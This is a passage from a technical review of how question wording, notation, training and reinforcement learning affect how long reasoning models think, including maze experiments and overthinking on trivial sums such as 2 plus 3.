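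This is some of the best evidence that framing can trigger the wrong kind of reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about thinking length. The main result concerns accuracy, and the researchers couldn't read o3's reasoning to confirm the explanation. The questions are also so unusual that a model might reasonably treat them as mistyped. For example, someone who writes out the Birthday Paradox is more likely to want the probability than the number of rooms.

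A better comparison of reasoning length would use two equally long descriptions, each followed by a question asking how many rooms there are. One would give the odds of a shared birthday, and the other the colour of the walls and the number of chairs. Both would contain irrelevant details, but only the first would resemble a famous problem. If models answered both correctly but thought much longer about the birthday version, the framing would be the likely cause.

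### Answer format and restated problems

Another way to change a question is to ask for a different kind of answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same questions in yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open form. They switched off the models' thinking mode and measured how often the models still wrote out reasoning before the answer. They didn't measure thinking length. The models were much more likely to give only an answer when the question supplied candidate answers.

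Similarly, across benchmarks, models with thinking switched off wrote visible reasoning least often on yes-or-no tasks and most often on open-ended ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash included visible reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. This measure counts even a single line of calculation as reasoning, so it is weak evidence of how much a model writes.

The format also changes how much work a question takes. Checking whether 7 is a factor of 91 takes one division, but finding the smallest prime factor of 91 means trying 2, 3 and 5 before reaching 7. When Lei and colleagues strictly demanded only an answer, average accuracy on open-ended tasks fell by about 15 percentage points across five models, while accuracy on the other formats stayed fairly stable. Some of the reasoning on open questions was therefore probably necessary. A model may think longer about an open question than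 about a yes-or-no version because the open question takes more work.

In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the answer format fixed and rewrote the rest of the problem. Some rewrites listed intermediate goals, some presented the problem as a different kind of task, and others removed story details or made the wording more symbolic. The team used automated checks, a language model and human reviewers to look for changes in meaning. Two people independently judged 240 rewrites and agreed on 95%.

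The study mainly measured accuracy rather than thinking length. Eight models solved between 43.7% and 63.6% of the original problems. When the researchers picked the best version of each problem after seeing the results, accuracy rose to between 80.0% and 86.4%. Picking versions this way exaggerates the benefit of rewording, because each rewrite gives the model another chance to succeed. But extra attempts at the original wording raised accuracy much less, so some of the improvement came from the new wording.

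One wording of a problem can therefore be much harder for a model than another. If a rewrite lists intermediate goals, the model has less planning to do, so shorter thinking would be appropriate. A test of surface cues would need versions that pass the same kind of meaning check and that the model solves at similar rates.

### Paraphrases of the same length

Paraphrasing a question without changing its length would remove one of these complications. The closest available result is in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (Hristov, 2026), but Hristov paraphrased a model's earlier reasoning, not the question. Models worked through tasks in several stages, using tools. Partway through, Hristov replaced their earlier reasoning with a paraphrase of 90% to 110% of its word count and let them continue.

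The paraphrases barely changed the typical length of later reasoning. Across 65 comparisons, the median change was +0.7% (95% confidence interval −8.2% to +9.7%). But when Hristov condensed the earlier reasoning into short notes, later reasoning was shorter in 151 of 172 comparisons. The median reduction ranged from 20% to 50% across the six models tested. Hristov suggests that the model may follow the concise earlier reasoning as an example.

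The null result makes it unlikely that rewording earlier reasoning has a large, consistent effect on length. It doesn't rule out large changes in both directions that cancel out. The paraphrases may also have altered the content, since successful runs fell from 68 to 59 out of 69. Most importantly, the wording of a question may affect a model's estimate of difficulty even if the wording of its earlier reasoning doesn't. Repeating the experiment with reworded questions would be fairly easy, and it would show how much reasoning length changes when prompt length and notation stay the same.

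### Notation

No published experiment seems to compare how long models think about the same problem written in words, in symbols and in LaTeX, the typesetting code for mathematics. Hu and Wang gave models sums in digits and in words, but mainly compared easier sums with harder ones. Formula and story questions with missing premises differ in more than notation, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of notation.

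*Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025) compares small models' performance on the same physics problems written in LaTeX and in plain text. For most models, the score for reasoning quality differed by only about two percentage points. Calculation accuracy varied a little more, with one model rising from 48% to 53% in plain text and another falling from 65% to 63%. Problems like these would suit a test of thinking length, because the notation changes while difficulty stays nearly constant.

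Changing the notation can also add work, however. In an extreme case, *ExtendAttack* replaces some characters in a prompt with numeric codes in different number bases. For example, the letter "a" has the code 97, which is 61 in base 16 and 1100001 in base 2. On HumanEval, this made o3's responses more than 2.7 times as long, with comparable accuracy. The programming problems were the same, but the model had to decode them first. The result shows that extra decoding work can lengthen a response, but it isn't evidence that unusual notation makes the original problem look harder.

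A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it, and it may split a number written in digits differently from the same number in words. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) varies the input format of simple tasks such as counting letters, and finds that accuracy depends on the format. If a model receives several letters as one token, it can't easily count them. A change in thinking length between two notations could therefore come from how the tokenizer splits them.

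A good experiment would use several hundred problems of varying difficulty, each written in words, plain symbols and LaTeX. For example, the same problem could appear as "half of eighteen", "18/2" or "\frac{18}{2}". The researchers would keep the instructions and answer format the same, and could add neutral text to equalize prompt length. They would keep only problems with similar pass rates in all three versions. They would also check accuracy with thinking switched off, since the pass rate with thinking on depends partly on how long the model thinks.

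Each version would need several runs. If the logarithm of length has a standard deviation of 0.5, as assumed earlier, running each version of 200 problems ten times would estimate the average difference between two notations to within about 3%, provided the effect was similar across problems. The researchers should also count the tokens the model uses to convert one notation into another. Ten such tokens would be negligible in a proof of 5,000 tokens but could be a large share of the thinking on "18/2".

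Including easy and hard problems would show how the effect of notation compares with that of difficulty. Suppose the model averaged 300 thinking tokens on easy problems written in words and 900 on the same problems in LaTeX, but 3,000 on hard problems in either notation. Difficulty would then have the larger effect overall, but notation would triple thinking length on the easy problems. A length probe could show whether that difference was already present before thinking began. Forcing the same first word in every run would show how much of the difference came from how the model opened its reasoning.

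## What training teaches models about length

Changing the wording of a question, or the first word of a model's reasoning, can change how long the model thinks. Models learn these associations in training. On one account, thinking length depends mostly on training, so a model writes a suitable amount on questions that resemble its training examples and an unpredictable amount on others. Length would then follow difficulty only where it did so in the training data.

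This is hard to test on large models because most developers keep their training data secret and few natural-language problems have an exact difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues avoided both problems in *Performative Thinking?* (2025) by training a small model on mazes.

### Mazes with a known difficulty

Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls, and the task is to get from a start cell to a goal cell. A*, a standard search algorithm, finds a shortest path. It gives each cell it reaches a score,

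f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h estimates the steps remaining. Here h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly "closes" the waiting cell with the lowest score and "creates" its open neighbours, until it closes the goal.

In one of the paper's examples, the start is at (18, 11) and the goal at (15, 12), with no walls between them. A* scores each cell by adding g, the number of steps from the start, to h, the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The start has g = 0 and h = 3 + 1 = 4. A* closes it and creates its four neighbours. The two nearer the goal score 1 + 3 = 4 and the two further away score 1 + 5 = 6, so A* continues with a nearer one. It finds a four-step path after 25 operations. The trace lists each operation with its coordinates and its g and h values, so its length is proportional to the number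 of operations. Palod and colleagues use that number as their measure of true difficulty.

The researchers took a small Qwen model, reset its weights to random values and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained it on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* trace and solution. They generated the mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open cells. The model learned to write a trace and then a path, so the trace stands in for thinking.

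The model produced a correct path on 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, compares the model's trace lengths with those of A* on such mazes. The rank correlation was 0.98, so the model's trace lengths ranked the mazes by difficulty almost exactly as A*'s did. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, perhaps because a few extremely long traces distort it much more than they distort a rank correlation.

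The link disappeared on "Searchformer-style" mazes, where both correlations were 0.02. A program makes these mazes by turning a random 30% to 50% of cells into walls, and unlike Wilson mazes, they can contain loops.

Palod and colleagues also tested the model on 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal. It solved only five, and on some it reached its 32,000-token limit without finding a path. They conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data rather than on how much computation it needs.

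But an empty grid isn't always easy for A*. Many cells tie for the lowest score, and in the example above A* closed all eight cells in the rectangle between start and goal. The open area in these tests measured 22 by 22 cells, so finding a path between opposite corners could take hundreds of operations. Even so, creating and closing all 484 cells would take fewer than 1,000 operations, or about 5,000 tokens, so the longest traces were far longer than even the worst case requires.

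Prompt length is an unlikely cause of the runaway traces. The prompt lists every wall. By the papers' descriptions, an empty grid has 416 wall cells, including a thick border, and a Wilson maze has 451, so the amount of text changed much less than the layout.

### What the maze results leave open

The model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes, so by pass rate they were all equally hard for it. A model that can't do a task at all may have no useful estimate of how much work the task needs, so the missing correlation could come from this failure rather than from a general property of trace length. The model's pass rate on the empty grids was only 5%, so we would expect long traces there if length followed difficulty for the model.

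Unfamiliar mazes that the model sometimes solves would make a better test. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a second model on Searchformer-style mazes, and it solved 41% of Wilson mazes and 62% of cave-like mazes, both unfamiliar types. Across all five maze types, its trace lengths had a rank correlation of 0.51 with those of A*. Calculating the correlation separately for the solved mazes of each unfamiliar type would show whether length still follows difficulty on mazes the model can solve.

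Another of their experiments suggests that it might. They trained a model only on Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on easier and harder ones. It solved 73% of mazes with traces below 1,000 tokens, and 93% of those solutions had a trace that followed the rules of A*. So the model could usually solve mazes easier than any in its training data if the layout was familiar. On the hardest group, with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved only 16%.

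Training on traces can also help when the traces don't fit the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes paired with A* traces randomly reassigned from other mazes, so the length of a trace was unrelated to the difficulty of its maze. This model solved 83% of Wilson mazes, compared with 80% for a model trained on matching traces and 10% for one trained on solutions alone. So the fact that a model does better when it writes traces is poor evidence that their length suits the problem.

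All of these models learned by imitating an algorithm, but many large reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When Valmeekam and colleagues added reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes, the Wilson model's accuracy rose to 90% on Wilson mazes but stayed at zero on Searchformer-style ones. The published length correlations appear to come from the models before this stage, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning would tie length more closely to difficulty.

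Large models also train on far more varied text, so a new question is less likely to be completely unfamiliar. Within some tasks, their thinking length correlates with human response times, even after controlling for prompt length. The maze experiment shows that a correlation on familiar problems can vanish on unfamiliar ones, but not how often this happens in large models. A more direct test would use a model with public training data and check whether, among questions with equal pass rates, it thinks longer about those that least resemble its training examples.

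### Longer thinking on questions already solved

Training can also make a model think longer about easy questions that give it no reason to. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, samples several attempts at each question and compares their rewards. Attempt i has the advantage

A(i) = (R(i) − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards).

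If three of four attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the incorrect one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +0.58, and the incorrect one has an advantage of about −1.73. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the incorrect one less likely. If all four are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the question has no direct effect on the model.

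*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked questions that a model already answered correctly in every attempt when training began. The model's responses to these questions still grew longer during reinforcement learning, and also during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The same happened on test questions, which had no effect on training, so a few failures on the training questions can't explain the growth.

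To look for a cause, Wu and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce another stretch of reasoning. These words became more common on both easy and hard questions. The researchers suggest that hesitating and checking help on hard questions, so the reward strengthens these habits. They think the habits then spread to easy questions because the same weights produce every response.

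A length floor could arise this way. If a model learned to check its work twice on every question, and each check took 150 tokens, it would write at least 300 tokens even when the answer was obvious. But the habit in this experiment wasn't completely uniform. The words increased more on hard questions than on easy ones, so some of the adjustment to difficulty survived, or perhaps even grew.

Wu and colleagues also tried to reverse the growth. They sampled 32 attempts per question and, when all were correct, cut off any attempt more than three standard deviations longer than the average. An attempt cut off before its final answer lost its reward, which taught the model to avoid such lengths. The cuts affected fewer than 0.5% of responses. The table shows the effect of the full training recipe on two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with average length in tokens and accuracy in brackets.

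| Model and stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before | 5,483 (84.0%) | 15,498 (30.0%) |
| 1.5B, after | 1,423 (89.9%) | 5,151 (52.2%) |
| 7B, before | 4,026 (92.2%) | 13,088 (55.1%) |
| 7B, after | 1,293 (94.3%) | 4,903 (62.6%) |

This training shortened the thinking by a slightly larger proportion on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, than on AIME. The 1.5B model wrote 2.8 times as much on AIME problems as on MATH-500 problems before the training and 3.6 times as much afterwards. Removing a fixed amount of habitual reasoning from every response would also raise this ratio, but responses to the hard problems shortened greatly too, so the training removed more than a small fixed amount.

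The cuts weren't the main reason for the shortening either, since the 1.5B model's average on AIME still fell from 15,498 to 6,879 tokens without them. The recipe also limited every training attempt to about 8,000 tokens and gave no reward to attempts that reached the limit without an answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore lengthen or shorten thinking, depending on the starting model and the limit. It can also change how length varies with difficulty. For example, the training method in *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) shortens responses to easy problems and lengthens those to hard ones.

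### Rewarding a whole response

When some attempts at a question succeed and others fail, training could also produce stopping failures, in which a model keeps checking an answer it already has. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If a model reaches the right answer after 200 tokens and spends another 600 checking it, training reinforces all 800 tokens, including any unnecessary checks.

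In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. They used a program to find the first sentence by which the correct answer had appeared, then counted words related to checking before and after that point. Both counts rose during training. Successful attempts also repeated their answer more often than failed attempts at the same question, so rewarding success would also strengthen repetition.

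These counts are only a rough sign of waste, since a check after the first correct answer can keep a model from abandoning that answer. Successful attempts can also contain more repetition without being longer overall. In the *Re²* (2026) experiments, reasoning grew steadily longer under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, even though wrong attempts were noticeably longer than correct ones. That growth can't come simply from longer attempts earning more reward. Checking and changes of approach may become more common because they help on some questions, and may also make failed attempts very long.

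In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that overthinking follows from rewarding only the answer, and that training must penalize length to fix it. They model reasoning as a series of decisions to continue or stop, and prove that if the reward depends only on the answer, no finite expected stopping time is optimal.

In practice, the reward is rarely so permissive, because token limits make endless reasoning fail and longer attempts at the same question are often less accurate. Where a model is always correct, a reward that ignores length favours neither long nor short reasoning, so it permits a length floor but doesn't set its height.

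In Zhai and colleagues' own measurements, the amount of reasoning varied widely between models. They split reasoning into steps and found the earliest step after which the model, when forced to stop, gave the right answer. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, QwQ-32B averaged 23 steps and a Qwen3 thinking model 16, though the first step was enough in more than half of the correct attempts. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12 steps and a 7B model distilled from it 5.5. The argument about rewards applies to all four models, so the fourfold range must come from other differences, such as their training examples.

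### Long training examples and difficult ones

Developers often choose hard problems for training because they produce long reasoning. *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the difficulty itself matters. One comparison used two sets with the same number of examples and similar reasoning lengths. In the first set, each example joined two unrelated problems, such as how quickly 48 blacksmiths can shoe 60 horses and how many hot dogs remain after packing them in fours. In the second, each example was a single difficult problem, such as finding the angle at which a falling ladder starts to slip.

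Training on long examples and training on difficult ones worked about equally well. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination after training on either set. In a second comparison, which used problems built from several mathematical topics, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% after the long examples and 10% after the difficult ones. The exam has only 30 problems, so that gap is one problem, which is too small to show that either kind is better.

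These comparisons concern accuracy. Shen and colleagues ran a more useful experiment for studying thinking length. They varied the reasoning in the training examples from about 1,500 to 12,000 tokens while keeping problem difficulty the same. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 300 examples of each length and tested it on MATH500. The table shows the average reasoning length.

| Training examples | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
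|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 tokens | 2,148 | 8,247 |
| About 12,000 tokens | 4,716 | 15,695 |

Training on examples with reasoning eight times as long roughly doubled the length of the model's own reasoning on the same test problems. The difficulty of the problems can't explain that increase, so the examples must have partly determined how much the model wrote overall. But each model also wrote more than three times as much when its answer was wrong than when it was right. This is probably partly because those problems were harder, although mistakes can also lengthen reasoning. A model can therefore learn its typical length from the examples and still vary it from problem to problem.

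The model trained on longer reasoning was also more accurate (93% against 88%), so some of the added length may have been useful. Comparing the two models only on problems that both always solve would give a better estimate of the length floor.

### Openings learned from training text

A model can associate an opening word with long reasoning before any reinforcement learning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions well, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They made Olmo-3-7B begin its responses with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, about the same as that of a version trained with reinforcement learning, and its average response grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens.

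"Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in a late part of Olmo's training data. To test whether the word's effect comes from such examples, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of these data and retrained the model from an earlier stage. When made to begin with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. "Chicken" has nothing to do with mathematics, so the model must have learned the word's effect from the reasoning that followed it in the data.

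The openings change the style of the reasoning as well as its length. Phrases about checking appeared in 97% of responses that began with the "Okay" opening but 5% of those that began with "To". This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that distilled models think longer after "Okay" than after "To" on the same question. Reinforcement learning can make this kind of reasoning more common by making the "Okay" opening more likely. In Olmo, it raised the opening's probability from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the base model and the reinforcement-trained model made similar predictions when given the same preceding text.

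These findings may not apply to every model. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. They also studied reinforcement learning applied directly to base models, while commercial models go through several stages of training. Longer responses also weren't always more accurate. Some openings led to about twice as many tokens as "Okay" did, but lower accuracy than using no fixed opening.

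Training can give a phrase in the question a similar effect. In another edit, Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. Adding "Think duck duck goose" to the prompt then gave 17% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 6% without the edit. "Think step by step" gave about 17% too. Mathematical notation could become a cue for long thinking in the same way, if it often preceded long reasoning in training. A first test could compare how likely a model is to open with "Okay" when the same easy problem is written in words and in LaTeX. This would take little compute, since it requires only the probabilities of the first few tokens.

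## Long reasoning on trivial arithmetic

Habits that models learn in training should be easiest to see on questions that need almost no reasoning. On a sum such as 2 + 3, nearly everything a reasoning model writes after its first sentence is excess. That excess could come from an overestimate of the question's difficulty, a minimum reasoning length, or a failure to stop after reaching the answer. The evidence from easy questions only partly separates these explanations.

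### The "2 plus 3" response

In the best-known example, from December 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of the Qwen team's reasoning model, "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" (*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*). The model gave the right answer within 39 tokens and then wrote another 862.

The researchers count a new solution each time part of a response states an answer, and this response contains 13. The first just states that 2 plus 3 is 5. In later ones, the model breaks the addition into smaller steps, counts objects, checks by subtraction, solves a simple equation, and converts the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. The last two address whether modular arithmetic or a programming context would change the result. Several solutions repeat an earlier method, and GPT-4o sorted the 13 into seven strategies.

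To measure this kind of excess, Chen and colleagues define outcome efficiency, the average share of a response that the model needs to reach its first correct answer:

ξ = (1/N) Σ σ(i) · T̂(i) / T(i).

Here N is the number of questions, T(i) is the total number of tokens in response i, and T̂(i) is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor σ(i) is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. For the "2 plus 3" response, the efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%. If the model also reached the correct answer to a second question after 300 of 600 tokens and never solved a third, its efficiency over the three questions would be (0.043 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or about 18%.

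A wrong response scores zero whatever its length, so the measure mixes efficiency with accuracy. It also counts everything before the first correct answer as useful, so a model that took 900 tokens to output "5" and then stopped would score 100%.

The 901 tokens come from a single response, and length varies a lot between attempts. When the researchers sampled QwQ-32B-Preview ten times on each of a set of training problems, the shortest correct response averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. But the reasoning models in the comparison used, on average, about 20 times as many tokens on the arithmetic question as conventional models did, and DeepSeek-R1 used 936.

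*Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) prints in full a similar 619-token response from R1 to "What is the answer of 1 plus 2?" In both responses, R1 counts apples, counts fingers and moves along a number line. The difference between 619 and 936 tokens could easily be chance, but the shared sequence of checks looks like a learned routine.

### More solutions on easier problems

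On MATH500, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions per problem at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but only 3.0 at levels 4 and 5. R1's average fell from 4.6 to 3.9. Both models still wrote more tokens in total as the level rose, because their solutions to harder problems were much longer. The table shows averages for QwQ-32B-Preview on three sets of questions. The easiest set is ASDIV, a collection of elementary-school word problems. The last column divides the average tokens by the average number of solutions.

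| Questions | Solutions | Tokens | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 3.5 | 742 | 212 |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 773 | 249 |
| MATH500 | 3.2 | 2,408 | 752 |

The model wrote about three and a half times as much per solution on MATH500 as on the easier ASDIV, while the number of solutions per problem barely changed and, if anything, was lower on MATH500. Total length therefore rose with difficulty mainly because each solution to a harder problem was longer.

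Chen and colleagues conclude that overthinking is worse on easy problems. Their count of solutions may exaggerate the difference, because it includes a check only if the check states an answer. When a model checks 2 + 3, every check ends in "5". On a competition problem, the model may go back over one step of an algebraic argument without restating the final answer, and that check isn't counted as a solution.

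### Testing the three explanations

A fixed minimum number of tokens can't explain the full length of the "2 plus 3" response. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 742 tokens on ASDIV, so any minimum that applies to all questions must be lower than that, which leaves at least 160 of the 901 tokens unexplained. A habit of checking about the same number of times on every question fits the averages better, because it would keep the number of solutions nearly constant while total length rose with difficulty. The minimum would then be a number of checks, and each check would take more tokens on a harder problem.

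Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested Qwen3-235B with its thinking mode on and off, using easy problems from ASDIV and GSM8K sorted by school grade. The table shows the model's accuracy in each mode and the average length of its thinking in words.

| Questions | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Words of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV grade 1 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 256 |
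| ASDIV grade 2 | 92.9% | 95.9% | 275 |
| ASDIV grade 3 | 89.0% | 96.8% | 350 |
| ASDIV grade 4 | 83.4% | 93.4% | 451 |
| ASDIV grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 554 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 890 |

Qwen3-235B's thinking length is nearly flat from grade 1 to grade 2 problems but doubles by grade 5. If a floor alone set the length on easy problems, it would stay flat until a problem needed more than the minimum. The model may therefore have a floor of roughly 250 words, but it adjusts its thinking length even among problems for young children. The GPT-OSS models in Hu and Wang's study likewise used more tokens on the harder versions of short sums.

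The table doesn't show that the adjustment follows difficulty alone. In both modes, the model was about as accurate on GSM8K as on grade 5 problems, yet it thought 60% longer on GSM8K. GSM8K problems often take several steps, which could justify the extra thinking, but a problem with more steps usually has a longer statement.

Bare sums have far fewer surface cues than story problems. The question "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" is short and contains no mathematical notation, whereas a story problem presents a similar sum in several sentences. If length or notation made a model overestimate the work, the bare sum should get the shorter response. However, QwQ-32B-Preview's one response to it was longer than the model's average response to story problems. A single response can't establish that bare sums get more thinking, but it shows that the model can write at length without cues that make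 a question look hard.

R1 considers whether "plus" might have another meaning only after three confirmations, and QwQ-32B-Preview brings up modular arithmetic only in its last two solutions. These late doubts look more like a search for something new to check than a sign that the models treated the question as a possible trick because it was so easy. An initial misestimate of that kind would more naturally lead to doubts at the start.

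The position of the first answer fits a stopping failure better. On ASDIV, QwQ-32B-Preview's first solution averaged 287 tokens, and the rest of the response added about 455. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model with nearly the same accuracy, needed 166 tokens for its whole response. QwQ-32B-Preview therefore wrote roughly 576 more tokens, about four fifths of them after it had stated an answer. Across all the test sets and both reasoning models, more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer had it in the first solution.

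A model may keep writing after its answer because it habitually runs a fixed number of checks or because it fails to detect that it has finished. These are hard to tell apart, since both produce text after the answer. The number of checks should be similar across attempts if it is a habit, and should vary more, perhaps from one to twelve, if the model fails to detect that it has finished. Repeating the "2 plus 3" question a few hundred times would show which pattern holds.

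Misestimates of difficulty would be easier to find on arithmetic that looks hard but isn't, such as 1 raised to an enormous power, which is still 1. A researcher could ask for the remainder when 1 to the power 48,215,977 is divided by 1,000, and then ask the same question about 3 to that power. The prompts would differ by one digit, but only the second would require real calculation. If a model thought for a similar time about both, the large exponent would be a likely cause. If it thought briefly about the first, it would have identified the problem as easy despite the exponent.

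A length probe could add to this test, but Sheng and colleagues used theirs on MATH problems and AlpacaEval requests, which don't isolate trivial sums. A prediction of 2,000 tokens for "2 plus 3" would point to a misestimate. A prediction of 700 would be harder to interpret, because it would already include any habitual rechecking.

### Steering on easy questions

When Sheng and colleagues subtracted their steering vector on the level 1 problems of MATH500 and 100 questions from MMLU, the models thought for much less time and stayed about as accurate. The researchers suggest that models may wrongly allocate effort to easy tasks, which would mean they misjudge how much thinking those tasks need.

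The vector's construction makes that reading doubtful. It is the average difference between harder MATH problems and level 1 problems, so the average level 1 problem lies at zero along it. Subtracting the vector therefore moves an easy problem past the point where easy problems normally lie, rather than back to that point from among the hard ones. The models wrote more than they needed even when their hidden states were typical of the easiest questions, which favours a minimum length or a failure to stop over an overestimate of difficulty.

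The experiment can't distinguish a floor from a stopping failure, because steering would shorten the thinking in either case. Recording where the first correct answer appears, with and without steering, would help tell them apart. If steering mostly removed text after the first correct answer, the models had been failing to stop. The MMLU accuracy result is also imprecise, because 100 questions are too few to detect a loss of a few percentage points.

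Steering did reduce accuracy on some other tasks that the models usually solved. One was to work out the output of a short program, which takes careful work but little insight. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 0.2 cut QwQ-32B's thinking from 1,682 to 1,054 tokens and its accuracy from 99.1% to 93.7%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's thinking fell from 1,202 to 231 tokens and its accuracy from 79.5% to 52.1%. So a high pass rate doesn't mean a model could do without most of its reasoning.

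### Benchmarks of basic arithmetic

Larger tests of arithmetic show that long responses to simple tasks are common. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 tasks, such as adding, dividing, sorting, finding a median and counting even numbers. A program generated new problems for each test, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Phi-4, a conventional model, averaged 379 tokens and 78.9% accuracy, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, averaged 6,066 tokens and 72.2%.

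These averages cover more than trivial sums. Some problems involve sorting or adding 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and even Phi-4 fails about a fifth of the time. In an example closer to "2 plus 3", both models solved the same division problem. Phi-4 used 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 and checked its result three times.

When the researchers limited responses to 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy fell to 53.5%. They suggest that reasoning models rely on a large, fixed amount of exploration whatever the problem. But in their own examples, Phi-4-reasoning used 312 tokens to sort a list and 4,837 to add eight numbers, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed amount. Accuracy may also have fallen only because the limit cut off many responses before they gave a final answer.

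The results for the Qwen3 family are better evidence of a shared habit. Accuracy rose from 50.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 86.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model, so the tasks were much easier for the larger one. Its responses should therefore have been shorter if length followed each model's own pass rate, but they averaged 3,608 tokens, compared with 3,163 for the smaller model. Length could still have followed the number of operations, which is the same for every model, or all the Qwen3 models may have learned a similar routine.

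The researchers also read about 5,000 responses and sorted the long ones by content. They found repeated verification, self-contradiction and irrelevant exploration, but in about 11% of cases they found useful decomposition into smaller steps. Fewer than 2% were breakdowns, such as endless repetition of one character. Srivastava and colleagues reserve the term "stopping failure" for these breakdowns, but here it also covers cases such as a model verifying a correct division three times.

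Some commercial models let the user set the level of reasoning effort. On these arithmetic tasks, o3 was 97% accurate at the low, medium and high settings and wrote only about 8% more at the higher ones. GPT-5 was also 97% accurate at both medium and high. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92% with thinking disabled, 93% with some thinking, and 92% at its maximum budget. Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't adapt their reasoning to the problem. The small increase for o3 supports the opposite reading at least as well, because a model that adapts its reasoning to difficulty would write little more on easy tasks even when the setting allowed it. Accuracy of 97% also leaves little room for improvement.

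### How much thinking comes after the best answer

Guan, Li and colleagues (October 2026) located the surplus more precisely in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, though on harder questions than simple sums. They sampled 16 attempts per question from six models. They divided each attempt into steps of about 256 tokens, cut the thinking off after each step, and had the model answer 16 times from that point. They counted as surplus all thinking after the earliest point at which the model reached its highest measured accuracy.

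On average, 64.3% of the thinking was unnecessary. The share was 78.8% on MATH500 and 57.2% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which are much harder. But thinking to the end did less harm on MATH500, where it lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points from its peak, compared with 4.9 on AIME.

The loss of accuracy is probably smaller than these figures, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of 20 points in its thinking. With 16 answers per point, the highest measured accuracy would typically be about 73%, so accuracy would seem to fall by 23 percentage points even though it never changed. Noise matters less on MATH500, where models answer most questions correctly nearly every time.

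A rough calculation for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B counts against a length floor, because the number of surplus tokens grows on harder problems. The surplus was 82.4% on MATH500 and 62.9% on AIME. A fixed number of surplus tokens could also produce that difference, since it would make up a larger share of short responses. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, the same model averaged 4,026 tokens on MATH-500 and 13,088 on AIME 2024. Multiplying the percentages by these averages gives a surplus of about 3,300 tokens on MATH500 and 8,200 on AIME. The surplus would grow this way if the model kept rechecking and each recheck took longer on a harder problem.

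The share also differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two attempts by the same model at the same question. The hidden states before thinking are identical in both attempts, so an initial misestimate can't explain the difference. Some of it is measurement noise, but the rest must arise after thinking begins, which again suggests that models don't reliably detect when they have finished.

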